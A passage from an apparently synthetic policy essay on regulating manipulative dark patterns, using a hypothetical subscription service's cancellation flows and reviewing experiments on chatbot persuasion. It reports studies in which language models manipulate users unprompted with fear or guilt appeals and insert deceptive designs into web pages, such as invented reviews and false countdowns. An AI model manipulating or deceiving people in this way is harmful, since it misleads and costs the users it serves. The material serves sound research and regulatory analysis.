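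Article 25 of the Digital Services Act doesn't apply to Ladle because it is not an online platform, but Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply. The GDPR also applies to builds 3 and 4 if they use personal data to decide who sees what.

### Is €36 significant harm?

Together, the customers lose:

10,000 × €36 = €360,000

Under the AI Act, this question matters only for builds 3, 4 and 5, because the first two are not AI. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* requires the effect on each individual to be significant, and a loss of €36 is unlikely to qualify. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites and police* lists among the prohibited practices AI-enabled dark patterns that manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments", and three months of recipes is not substantial for most people.

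The Commission's reading seems better, although its guidelines do not bind courts and a regulator could argue for the opposite answer from the text of Article 5(1)(a). That article also covers significant harm to a "group of persons", and the group here has lost €360,000. But if a court simply added up the losses, taking 36 cents from each of a million people would also be significant harm, and the threshold would exclude very little that a large company does.

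The result depends on how the loss is spread. If 100 customers lost €3,600 each, the total would still be €360,000, but each loss would probably be significant. The average loss can also be small even when some customers are seriously harmed. Suppose 50 of Ladle's customers are deep in debt, and the unwanted charges cause their rent payments to fail, costing each of them another €500. The harm to those 50 might be significant even though the other 9,950 lost only €36 each.

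Ladle would be in a worse position if its regression used missed payments to predict who would give up on cancelling. Ladle could then more easily foresee that the extra pages would hurt people in financial trouble, and a regulator could argue that the system exploited their economic situation, which Article 5(1)(b) prohibits.

EU consumer law requires none of these calculations because the Directive focuses on the customer's decision, and paying for another month is a decision whether it costs €12 or €1,200. The size of the loss may affect the penalty, but not whether Ladle broke the law.

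In the United States, the total would help the FTC argue that Ladle's practices are unfair, but the agency wouldn't need the total to show that the countdown or the invented fee was deceptive.

### What the fines could be

Suppose that Ladle has a turnover of €1 billion, all of it in the EU:

| Rule | Maximum fine | Amount for Ladle |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €70 million |
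| Current EU consumer law, in coordinated cross-border cases | At least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned | At least €40 million if the case covers every country where Ladle sells |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, if the Commission enforces it | 6% of worldwide turnover | €60 million |

The Future of Privacy Forum gives the AI Act's maximum, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog gives the two consumer law figures. If a coordinated case covered only countries that account for a quarter of Ladle's sales, the €40 million would fall to €10 million.

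Even €10 million is almost 28 times what the customers lost, and a regulator would probably impose a fine much lower than any of these maximums. It therefore has little reason to try to meet the AI Act's extra conditions just because that law has a higher limit.

### A static page written by a language model

Now suppose a Ladle employee asks a language model for "a cancellation page that makes people give up". The model writes one with a false countdown and a hidden exit. The employee copies it to the website, where every customer sees the same page.

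The language model is part of an AI system, but the page is fixed-rule software that runs without it, and customers never interact with the model. Ladle could therefore argue that no AI system is manipulating them. That argument might fail, because the European Commission writes that the ban on deceptive techniques may cover "deceptive AI-generated content" as well as chatbots. Even then, the page would probably fall outside the ban, because €36 is too small a loss.

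Under the AI Act, the company that supplies the language model is its provider, and Ladle is a deployer because it uses the system professionally. The Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to forbid prohibited uses in their terms, while deployers must not bypass those safeguards. If the employee had to trick the model into writing the page, Ladle would bear most of the blame.

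Consumer law makes this simpler. Ladle is responsible for what the page tells customers because it is the trader and published the page. It can't defend a false deadline by saying that a model wrote it. The employee's request might even help a regulator show that the obstruction was deliberate.

### A product with one learned component

In the other mixed case, Ladle buys a small text classifier from a supplier. Customers type their reason for leaving, and the classifier labels it "price", "time" or "other". Ladle then shows the reply an employee wrote for that label. A programmer has also put the false countdown on every page.

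The classifier is the learned component, so it is the natural place to start when identifying the AI system. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition don't explain exactly where an AI system ends and the rest of a product begins. But in an example about a corporate assistant, the Commission distinguishes the system's internal operation from the "broader customer service workflow" around it, which suggests that an AI system can be smaller than the product that contains it.

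Without the classifier, the countdown would still appear on every page, so the AI system is not what deceives customers. But if Ladle used the classifier's labels to show the countdown only to people who complained about the price, the classifier would help select the targets, and it would make more sense to assess the classifier and countdown together under the AI Act.

The supplier is the classifier's provider, and Ladle is its deployer. The Commission expects each company to take the measures that its role and control allow. A supplier of an ordinary text classifier may not know that a customer has put it beside a false countdown, so Ladle is much better able to prevent the problem. The supplier's position would be different if it sold a "retention" tool that learned which kinds of pressure kept people subscribed. If Ladle developed the classifier itself and used it under its own name,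 it would be both provider and deployer.

### Common mistakes in classifying a product

A company that stops its legal review after finding that its software is not AI would miss the clearest violation in this example, the countdown. A company can make the same mistake after finding that its software is AI but not prohibited. The European Commission warns that software can comply with the AI Act's bans and still break other EU laws.

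AI status also does not prove a violation. Suppose Ladle changed build 5 so that the language model truthfully explained what customers would lose and cancelled as soon as they asked. The chatbot would still be AI under the AI Act and in Texas, California and Utah, but it would probably break none of their rules on manipulation. If this is overlooked, a company may abandon a useful tool for no reason, and a regulator may spend months proving that a system is AI and still have no evidence that anyone suffered significant harm.

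A reviewer who examined only the screens in build 4 would see six fixed messages and might conclude that Ladle used no AI, while one who examined only the text classifier would find a harmless sorting tool and miss the countdown beside it. A review should therefore trace the process from the customer's first click to the final confirmation, and note at each step what the customer sees, which software chose it and who controls that software.

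## Whether learned systems manipulate differently from fixed software

The worked example assumed that all five of Ladle's cancellation processes did equal harm. In practice, a chatbot that argues with each customer might stop far more people from leaving than a countdown clock does, which would give lawmakers a reason to write special rules for learned systems. They could also justify such rules if learned systems target people more precisely, reach more of them, or manipulate them in ways that nobody designed. The evidence for undesigned manipulation is the strongest. Evidence for the other differences is weaker, partly because researchers have rarely tested a learned system and a fixed design on the same task.

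### Strength of effect

Fixed designs can change behaviour a great deal. In a preliminary paper, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) describe a field experiment with a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie banners people saw. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while changing only the banner's appearance had a smaller effect. Participants made these choices on real websites, but the choices cost them no money.

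Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested a paid offer. Participants took an online survey about privacy, but the privacy questions were decoys, as Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* explains. Near the end, the survey offered them a data protection and identity theft plan. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, they believed that their own money was at stake, though the researchers never charged them. Slides by Strahilevitz (2022) give the results:

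| Version of the offer | Accepted | Accepted, if quitting the survey counts as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| No dark pattern | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

The aggressive version almost quadrupled acceptance, although it also seems to have driven some people out of the survey.

The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues are also evidence about fixed text, because the manipulative goodbyes were set lines the researchers copied from real companion apps. After a neutral goodbye, participants stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. After a goodbye hinting that the companion had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity helped explain the difference, but enjoyment did not. A programmer could easily write that line into fixed software, though it might work less well without the GPT-4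 conversation that came before it.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, came closest to a direct comparison. They ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, a language model that Google has since superseded. Others read cards with fixed arguments that favoured one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive anyone. The table shows how many of the people who had leaned the other way switched to the favoured side:

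| Topic | Fixed cards | Chatbot told not to deceive | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The chatbot clearly beat the cards on investments and public policy, but on health it did so only when the researchers told it to manipulate. Its effect on spending was smaller. The share of people who staked a bonus payment on their investment choice rose from 52% with the cards to about 60% with the chatbot. Donations to a civic group and purchases of supplement trials did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

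These results don't show that learned systems are better at manipulation. The cards contained one-sided arguments, not dark patterns such as a false deadline. The chatbot could also respond to what people wrote, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may have helped them engage with the technical details of the investments. That would be persuasion, which is usually lawful. The public policy results fit this explanation. The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to and in 8.8% when they didn't, but the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people. Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear were slightly less likely to change someone's mind.

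Other experiments show that manipulative chatbots can shift beliefs, but they don't report a comparison with a fixed design. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), conversations with a language model moved the beliefs of 1,035 people by 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, gave almost the same figure. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief a chatbot was promoting, but only 3.3 points if the interface disclosed the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Both experiments measured beliefs straight after the chat, so the effects may not last.

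The large effect of disclosure suggests that chatbots' tactics work better when people don't notice them. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports that only 44–56% of participants recognised certain tactics, such as excessive flattery, even when asked to judge how manipulative the replies were. But people can also miss or give in to fixed designs. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who identified a manipulative design still reported that it influenced them, and notes a similar result for language models.

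The two experiments are too different for their numbers to rank the two kinds of software. The aggressive screens in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment almost quadrupled acceptance, while Gemini 3 Pro almost doubled the share of people who switched sides on investments. But Luguri and Strahilevitz compared the screens with a neutral offer, while the Gemini experiment compared the chatbot with cards that were already one-sided. The outcomes also differ, since one experiment measured agreement to a paid plan and the other measured changes of opinion. Neither involved an ordinary purchase. The evidence is consistent with learned systems being stronger than fixed software, weaker or about equal.

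### Personal targeting

Unlike a countdown clock, a language model can write a different appeal for each person. Akbulut and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that disagree about whether this makes the appeal more effective. In one, messages that generative AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In the other, a set of large experiments on political persuasion, personalisation had only small effects, and the amount of factual information in the replies mattered more. The studies defined personalisation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both were about persuasion, so neither shows how well a system can find and exploit someone's weaknesses.

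De Freitas and colleagues' results suggest that some tactics hardly need tailoring. Everyone in a group saw the same goodbye, and in a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint about one more thing to say worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The researchers also read a sample of replies from people who kept writing, and every sampled reply to that hint showed curiosity. If nearly everyone reacts the same way, a company gains little by working out whom to target.

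People differed more in how they responded to guilt. When the companion said that it existed only for the user and begged them to stay, 54% of those who kept writing replied politely and 21% pushed back. In a separate experiment, the begging message raised people's stated intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, while the hint had no significant effect. A system that could predict who would feel obliged to be polite might do much better than one that sent everyone the same plea, and it could avoid annoying the rest. No published experiment in this group tests whether a learned system can make such predictions from a conversation.

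Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India responded differently from people in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company could exploit such differences even without a learned system. For example, a programmer could write a rule that shows a guilt trip only to customers in one country, or only to those who have missed a payment. Learned systems can probably find less obvious patterns, but the danger comes as much from what the company knows about its customers as from how the software uses that information.

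### Scale and frequency

Dark patterns were already widespread before companies adopted language models. The most recent official sweep mentioned in *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) took place in 2024, when 26 privacy authorities examined more than 1,000 websites and apps. For online shops, the largest count in this report is still from the 2019 crawl in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, which found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of about 11,000 sites, including 234 deceptive ones on 183 sites. Popular sites were more likely to have dark patterns.

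The crawl also identified 22 outside companies whose tools let shops add dark patterns to their pages, and two of these companies openly advertised features that enable deceptive messages. A shop could therefore install a false notice about other customers' purchases without writing any code. One supplier's fixed script can reach the customers of every shop that installs it, so the number of people reached doesn't by itself distinguish a chatbot from a countdown clock.

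Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, measured how often language models produce manipulative or otherwise harmful replies. They sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of those models judge all the answers. On average, 48% of the conversations contained the behaviour that the prompt was meant to provoke:

| Behaviour | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text while rewriting or summarising it | 79% |
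| Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Producing harmful content, such as advice on committing crimes | 55% |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Favouring its developer's products | 29% |
| Reinforcing the user's views dishonestly | 13% |

Leaving out advice on committing crimes, which few people would call a dark pattern, only lowers the average to 47%. The rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Newer models have replaced all 14, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. The test also measured only what the models wrote. *AI Watchdog* describes a newer benchmark, ImpactBench, that uses simulated conversations to extend such tests to effects on people.

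The 48% from DarkBench isn't comparable with the 11% of shopping sites in the crawl, because Kran and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke bad behaviour, while the crawler imitated ordinary shopping. De Freitas and colleagues' figure of 37.4% is closer to normal use, because their test consisted only of saying goodbye, but it covers five companion apps that profit from keeping people engaged.

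Learned systems do make manipulation harder to detect, because their behaviour varies. An inspector who opens a page with a hidden "Decline" button will normally see the problem on the first visit. The companion app Chai responded manipulatively to 13.5% of goodbyes. If each reply is independent, an inspector who says goodbye five times has only about an even chance of seeing a single manipulative reply:

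1 − (1 − 0.135)⁵ ≈ 52%

With 20 attempts, the chance rises to about 94%. Regulators can therefore test chatbots from the outside, but they need many conversations or access to the company's logs. Fixed software can cause the same difficulty if it shows a dark pattern only to certain customers.

### Manipulation that nobody designed

There is better evidence that learned systems can manipulate people without being told to. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy experiments, 8.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had not asked for one and had told the model not to deceive anyone. The most common tactics were appealing to fear or guilt and unfairly blaming other groups.

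The goal that people give a model seems to strongly affect how often it manipulates. The researchers also simulated conversations in which a second model played the participant. Manipulative tactics appeared in 22.3% of replies when the first model had to persuade the participant, but in only 1.9% when it had to help them decide. These percentages are uncertain because a language model classified the replies, and it was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

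The companion apps' goodbyes are weaker evidence, because De Freitas and colleagues could not tell where they came from. But Flourish, the wellness app, never manipulated users, so using a language model does not make the behaviour inevitable. Flourish had no paid extras at the time and belongs to a public benefit corporation, which may have given its makers less reason to prolong conversations.

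Language models also put dark patterns into web pages when nobody asks for them. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate 1,080 parts of a shopping website, such as shopping carts and sign-up forms, and explain their design choices. Four people with design training then looked for deceptive features. Newer models have since superseded the four tested.

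| Instructions | Parts with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Follow principles of user-friendly design | 46.7% |
| No stated priority | 52.5% |
| Maximise sales, time on the site and similar measures | 68.3% |

Across all three sets of instructions, deceptive designs appeared in every banner advertising a deal and 82% of the forms for cancelling a membership, but in only 6% of search panels.

The definition of deception was broad. The most common feature was colour that the reviewers thought would steer people, such as a red button described in the model's output as a way to create urgency. Another was a sign-up form with no privacy notice. A court would probably find fewer of these pages unlawful than were counted as deceptive.

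Chen and colleagues also found that visual steering and hidden information made up 63% of the models' deceptive designs but less than 6% of those in the 2019 crawl of shops. They take this as a sign that language models rely on such tactics more than human designers do, but that conclusion is doubtful because the crawler could read only text.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), 20 people used ChatGPT to build a product page or checkout for an imaginary shoe shop. Only six of the first versions contained a dark pattern. The participants then asked twice for changes that would increase sales or newsletter sign-ups, without suggesting how. All 20 final pages contained at least one dark pattern, and the average was five. These patterns included invented customer reviews, false discounts and countdown timers.

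ChatGPT gave no warning about the dark patterns in these pages, and only four participants raised concerns when the researchers asked about the results. The sample was small, and the participants used GPT-4o or its smaller version, both of which newer models have since replaced. But the dark patterns included invented reviews, which are false and therefore much less debatable as dark patterns than a bright button.

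Better instructions may help, though not reliably. In a second study, Chen and colleagues told two of the models to protect users' welfare, privacy and freedom to choose. The share of parts with a deceptive design fell from 54% to 39%, but the differences between the sets of instructions were not statistically significant, and DeepSeek-V3's results hardly changed.

These pages weaken the case for treating learned and fixed software as opposites. A learned system chose the dark patterns, but a technology rule might miss the finished page, as it might miss Ladle's AI-written one. Unintended manipulation also existed before language models. Krauß and colleagues note that designers copy features from successful websites, sometimes without realising they are deceptive. Learned systems make such manipulation more likely, because a person can now get a complete page by stating a goal and may never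 consider how the page achieves it.

### An experiment that would settle the comparison

A decisive experiment would keep the product, the price and the customer's decision the same and change only the software. A subscription service could run it on customers who had agreed to take part in research and later asked to cancel. An ethics board would need to approve it, and everyone who paid for an unwanted month would get a refund. The company would assign each customer at random to one of six groups:

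| Group | What the customer encounters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral page | Cancellation in two clicks | Shows how many people stay without pressure |
| Manipulative page | Extra steps, a false deadline and a guilt trip | Measures a fixed design |
| Scripted chat | The same tactics in prewritten replies | Shows whether conversation adds anything |
| Honest language model | Truthful answers, and cancellation on request | Measures ordinary persuasion |
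| Retention-trained language model | Replies from a model trained to keep customers | Measures learned manipulation |
| Replayed language model | Replies that the trained model wrote for someone else with the same reason for leaving | Shows how much depends on tailoring |

If the retention-trained model kept more people than the scripted chat, learned systems would have a stronger effect on this task. If the replayed replies worked just as well, personal tailoring would not explain the difference. The researchers should never mention manipulative tactics to the trained model, so that any it uses are ones it picked up by itself. Reviewers who don't know which group the replies came from could then count those tactics.

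The main outcome should be how much money people paid after saying they wanted to leave. Because an honest discount also makes people stay, the researchers should also ask customers a month later whether they are glad they stayed, and offer to cancel immediately. Someone who is still happy with a discount they accepted has not suffered the same harm as someone who gave up on cancelling.

If a fixed design kept 42% of customers and a learned one kept 47%, the researchers would need about 1,550 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total would be about 9,300 people, slightly fewer than Akbulut and colleagues recruited. The researchers should also repeat the experiment when new models appear, since almost every model in the published studies is already out of date.

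Farronato and colleagues used a browser extension, which suggests a way to proceed if a company refuses to take part. Volunteers could install an extension that replaced the cancellation pages of services they already used. Subscription companies probably also have some of the answers in their own A/B tests, so a regulator that can demand those records might learn more than a university could, and sooner.

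## How to choose between a technology rule and a behaviour rule

Lawmakers have to choose between technology rules and behaviour rules without waiting for such an experiment. Lawyers have debated this choice for decades, usually under the name "technology neutrality".

"Technology-neutral" has several meanings. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) separates the aims behind the term, which include treating technologies with the same effects alike and writing laws that don't need frequent revision. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) distinguishes laws that ignore technology from laws that concern one technology but don't favour any way of building it. The EU AI Act is largely neutral in the second sense, because it covers both neural networks and expert systems, but it is still a technology rule. A legislator who asks only for a "neutral" law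 therefore still has to choose between a technology rule and a behaviour rule.

### The case for behaviour rules

A customer who pays €36 for three unwanted months loses the same amount whether an employee wrote the guilt trip or a model learned it. An AI-only rule would protect the customer only in the second case, and the customer couldn't tell from the screen which kind of software was responsible. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the argument against AI-only rules furthest in *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), which argues that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such.

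The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has shown how a behaviour rule can work for AI. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA tells businesses that the same consumer law applies whether customers deal with a person or an AI agent. It gives examples of what agents do, such as processing refunds and answering queries, but doesn't define "AI agent". It doesn't need to, because a business gains nothing by arguing that its refund software is too simple to be an agent.

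The CMA nevertheless expects specific precautions. Businesses should test an agent before deploying it, have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly, and fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. They are responsible for what the agent does even if another company built it. An agent must not make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights, as a chatbot that keeps refusing to cancel would. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, compared with 7% under the AI Act. The guidance is not binding, as the law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer law behind it is.

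Equal harm doesn't always justify equal precautions. A cyclist and a lorry driver can both break a pedestrian's leg, and both are liable if they were careless, but only the lorry driver needs a licence. If learned systems were more likely to manipulate people, lawmakers could reasonably demand more from the companies that use them. Evidence that learned systems can manipulate people without being designed to is a reason for extra precautions with those systems, but it doesn't justify allowing fixed software to do the same harm.

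Behaviour rules also give companies no reason to relabel or rebuild their software. Suppose Ladle's learning algorithm, the fourth build in the worked case, has found which of six screens works best on each group of customers. A programmer could copy its choices into a table of if-then rules and switch the algorithm off. Customers would see almost the same screens as before, but Ladle could argue that a technology rule no longer applies because its software only carries out rules written by people. A court might reject that argument because the if-then rules came from data, but under a behaviour rule the argument would be irrelevant.

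Companies can still relabel their conduct under a behaviour rule, by calling a guilt trip a "retention message" or ordinary persuasion. But the resulting dispute is about what happened to the customer, and regulators can investigate it by looking at what customers saw. A dispute over whether a system uses inference may require the code and the training records.

### Do behaviour rules last longer?

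The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false deadlines, and that ban still covers today's fake countdown clocks. The AI Act needed major changes before it became law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk sees those changes as a success because they gave the EU a dedicated regime for such models and institutions that can refine it. Uuk is right that a technology rule can adapt, but the timing was lucky, because ChatGPT arrived while the negotiations were still open. Had it arrived two years later, the same changes would have required amending a finished law.

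Ohm (2010), in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, argues that it is good for technology-specific laws to go out of date, because legislators then have to reconsider them. Ohm was writing about police surveillance, where a law that automatically covers new technology can give the state powers that nobody debated. But when a manipulation rule goes out of date, consumers lose protection until legislators act.

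Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, uses American copyright law to argue that technology-neutral wording often works badly for technologies its drafters didn't foresee. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) criticises more broadly the EU's hope of writing lasting AI rules. It argues that AI develops unpredictably, and recommends modular rules with several triggers, which regulators can adapt as they learn more.

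*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It argues that legislators should hold back and let judges adapt general law case by case, because forecasts about technology are so unreliable. This argument supports old behaviour rules better than new ones, and it is weaker when companies settle before a verdict, as Amazon did over Prime.

Behaviour rules seem to last longer than technology rules, but mainly because courts and regulators keep reinterpreting them. Writing general rules saves legislators work that courts and regulators then have to do later.

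### What happened with New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* concerns hiring rather than manipulation, but it is a useful comparison because researchers and state auditors have examined what companies did when their duties depended on a definition. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023.

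New York City's AI hiring law covered only tools that derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The tool also had to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limited this second condition to employers that relied on the tool's output alone, gave it more weight than any other criterion, or used it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gave a tool's score and an interview equal weight could therefore fall outside the law, while a competitor that gave the same vendor's score slightly more weight had to pay for an audit.

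For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for the required documents, as a determined job applicant might. They searched in October and November 2023:

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

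These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have sent the notice only to people who applied. Many could have decided that the law didn't cover them. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer saying its tool wasn't really the kind the law covers. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

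Employers also had a reason not to publish unfavourable audits. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day is $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but an unfavourable audit could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the level below which American regulators commonly suspect discrimination. This may be because the tools were fair or because employers published mostly good results.

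In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the state auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When they made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the responsible department. The city agreed to most of the recommended changes, and its *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a new study of how such tools affect employees.

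This is good evidence against letting companies decide privately whether a law covers them, but weaker evidence against technology rules as such, because the list of techniques was broad and much of the employers' discretion came from the test of how heavily they relied on a score. The sample was also limited to employers likely to hire graduates of one university, and poor enforcement may explain some of the silence.

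An AI-only manipulation rule could still have the same problem as the hiring law, because customers can't see whether software infers anything, just as applicants can't see how an employer weighs a score. A behaviour rule is less exposed to this problem because customers see the false deadline themselves. *Null Compliance* recommends basing the hiring law on a tool's purpose instead. The law would then cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how it was built or what the employer said about its use.

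### The case for technology rules

Behaviour rules mostly take effect after a company has misled someone, while a technology rule can require precautions before anyone uses the product. A technology rule can also place duties on the developer. Consumer law usually holds the trader responsible, but a shop that rents a chatbot may be unable to retrain the model or even find out how its supplier trained it.

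General law can require precautions too, as the CMA's guidance does. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC asks the EU to make "fairness by design and by default" part of the professional care that every business owes consumers. But both focus on the business that deals with the customer. That business could use its contract to require its supplier to run tests, but a small shop has little bargaining power against a large AI company, so there is still a case for placing duties on developers.

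Some precautions also make sense only for learned systems. An inspector can read the countdown clock's code and know what it will do, so testing it hundreds of times would waste money. A language model needs repeated tests because nobody can list its replies in advance. If it manipulates customers in 1% of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing this at least once in 300 tests is:

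1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

That is a modest amount of work compared with the possible harm. If a million customers used the chatbot, a 1% rate would affect about 10,000 of them.

Logging is useful whenever different customers see different things, even if people wrote the rules that decide who sees what. A duty to keep logs should therefore depend on whether the software personalises what customers see, while a duty to test for unplanned behaviour should depend on whether the software learned from data.

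Supporters of technology rules also say that such rules give companies clearer notice. A company with a chatbot will probably realise that a law on "AI systems" concerns it, but it may not think of its cancellation process as an "unfair commercial practice". Technology rules do have this advantage for products that are obviously AI, but not for disputed cases such as Ladle's logistic regression.

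Notice to consumers is a better example. A technology rule can require a chatbot to identify itself as AI. Under its general approach, the CMA says businesses should tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, so each business has to judge what would matter to its customers. A fixed duty is easier to follow and check, and adding a line of text costs almost nothing.

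Nobody may have intended what a learned system does, but that is a reason to drop intent requirements rather than to choose a technology rule. The Directive and Section 5 of the FTC Act already apply to unintentional deception. Texas has a technology rule, but it requires intent and would probably miss most learned manipulation. Removing the intent requirement solves this problem for every kind of software, without a definition of AI.

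Proof remains difficult even without an intent requirement, because the company holds the logs and training records. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, argues that traders should have to explain themselves and disclose evidence once something indicates an unfair practice. BEUC makes a similar proposal. For example, if a customer had screenshots of a chatbot refusing three times to cancel, the company would have to produce its records and show that the process was fair. This would help with both fixed and learned software. It would also burden some honest businesses with poor records, so a complaint alone should not be enough to trigger the requirement.

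### What vague behaviour rules cost

A general rule leaves companies unsure where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. EU laws add to the confusion by using different words for similar conduct, including "coerce", "deceive", "subvert" and "materially distort". Goodwin (2025) warns that these differences could lead to parallel enforcement under several laws. In *The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act*, written for online platforms, Freshfields counts twelve EU acts that already address dark patterns. The overlap is real, although law firms' clients have an interest in fewer rules.

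The Directive is easier to apply than Article 25 of the Digital Services Act partly because the Court of Justice has interpreted it in more than seventy judgments. Article 25 uses broad terms that the Act doesn't define. Legislators who want a new behaviour rule should therefore reuse wording that courts have already interpreted, even if it sounds old-fashioned.

Vague rules can also catch lawful persuasion. Suppose Ladle truthfully tells people who want to leave that they will lose their €12 price and that new customers pay €15. If a fifth of them stay, the message has clearly changed their decisions, but by giving them a relevant fact. Similarly, an app for people giving up smoking might respond to a cancellation with "You've gone 40 days without a cigarette. Are you sure?" This message is emotional and probably effective, but it may be what the user signed up for.

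A rule based only on effects would make both messages suspect. The rule should therefore also require an improper method, such as a falsehood, an obstacle or unreasonable pressure. People will still disagree about what is unreasonable, and cautious companies may drop some harmless messages. A list of banned designs gives companies more certainty, but Freshfields objects that such a list may be too specific to cover new practices. The Directive avoids this problem by combining its blacklist with a general clause.

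Both technology rules and behaviour rules can be vague. The AI Act's bans rely on undefined terms, and companies must also work out whether their software counts as AI. Washington's chatbot law is more precise about conduct because it lists tactics. A general consumer law could include the same list and be just as clear about those tactics.

### Four ways to draft the rule

The forbidden conduct is the same in all four drafts below, so that only the trigger and the added duties differ.

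| Option | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Behaviour only | "A trader must not deceive a consumer, or unreasonably pressure or obstruct them, in a way likely to change their decision." |
| AI only | "A trader must not use an AI system to deceive a consumer, or to unreasonably pressure or obstruct them, in a way likely to change their decision." A definition of "AI system" follows. |
| General ban with added duties | The behaviour-only ban, plus: "A trader that uses a learned system to deal with consumers must test it for these practices before release and after major changes. The supplier must provide the information needed for those tests." |
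| Functional trigger | "A trader that uses software to choose what individual consumers see, or to act for them without confirmation, must not use it for these practices and must record what it showed or did." |

Ladle's five cancellation processes give a rough comparison:

| Option | Coverage of the five builds | What a regulator must prove | Easiest way to avoid it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
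| Behaviour only | All five | The practice and its likely effect | Argue that the pressure was reasonable | Disputes over persuasion |
| AI only | The learning algorithm and the language model; the regression is disputed | The same, and that the software is AI | Replace the model with written rules | Classifying software |
| General ban with added duties | All five, with testing for the three that learned from data | The same as for behaviour only; missing tests are a separate breach | Escape the testing duty, but not the ban | Testing |
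| Functional trigger | The regression, the learning algorithm and the language model | The practice, its likely effect, and that software chose what individuals saw | Show everyone the same manipulative page | Storing records safely |

The behaviour-only draft costs honest companies the least because it requires no classification or paperwork. Its weakness is that the regulator may learn about a manipulative chatbot only after thousands of people have used it. Without mentioning AI, a legislature could reduce that weakness by giving regulators the power to demand logs and by shifting the burden of proof.

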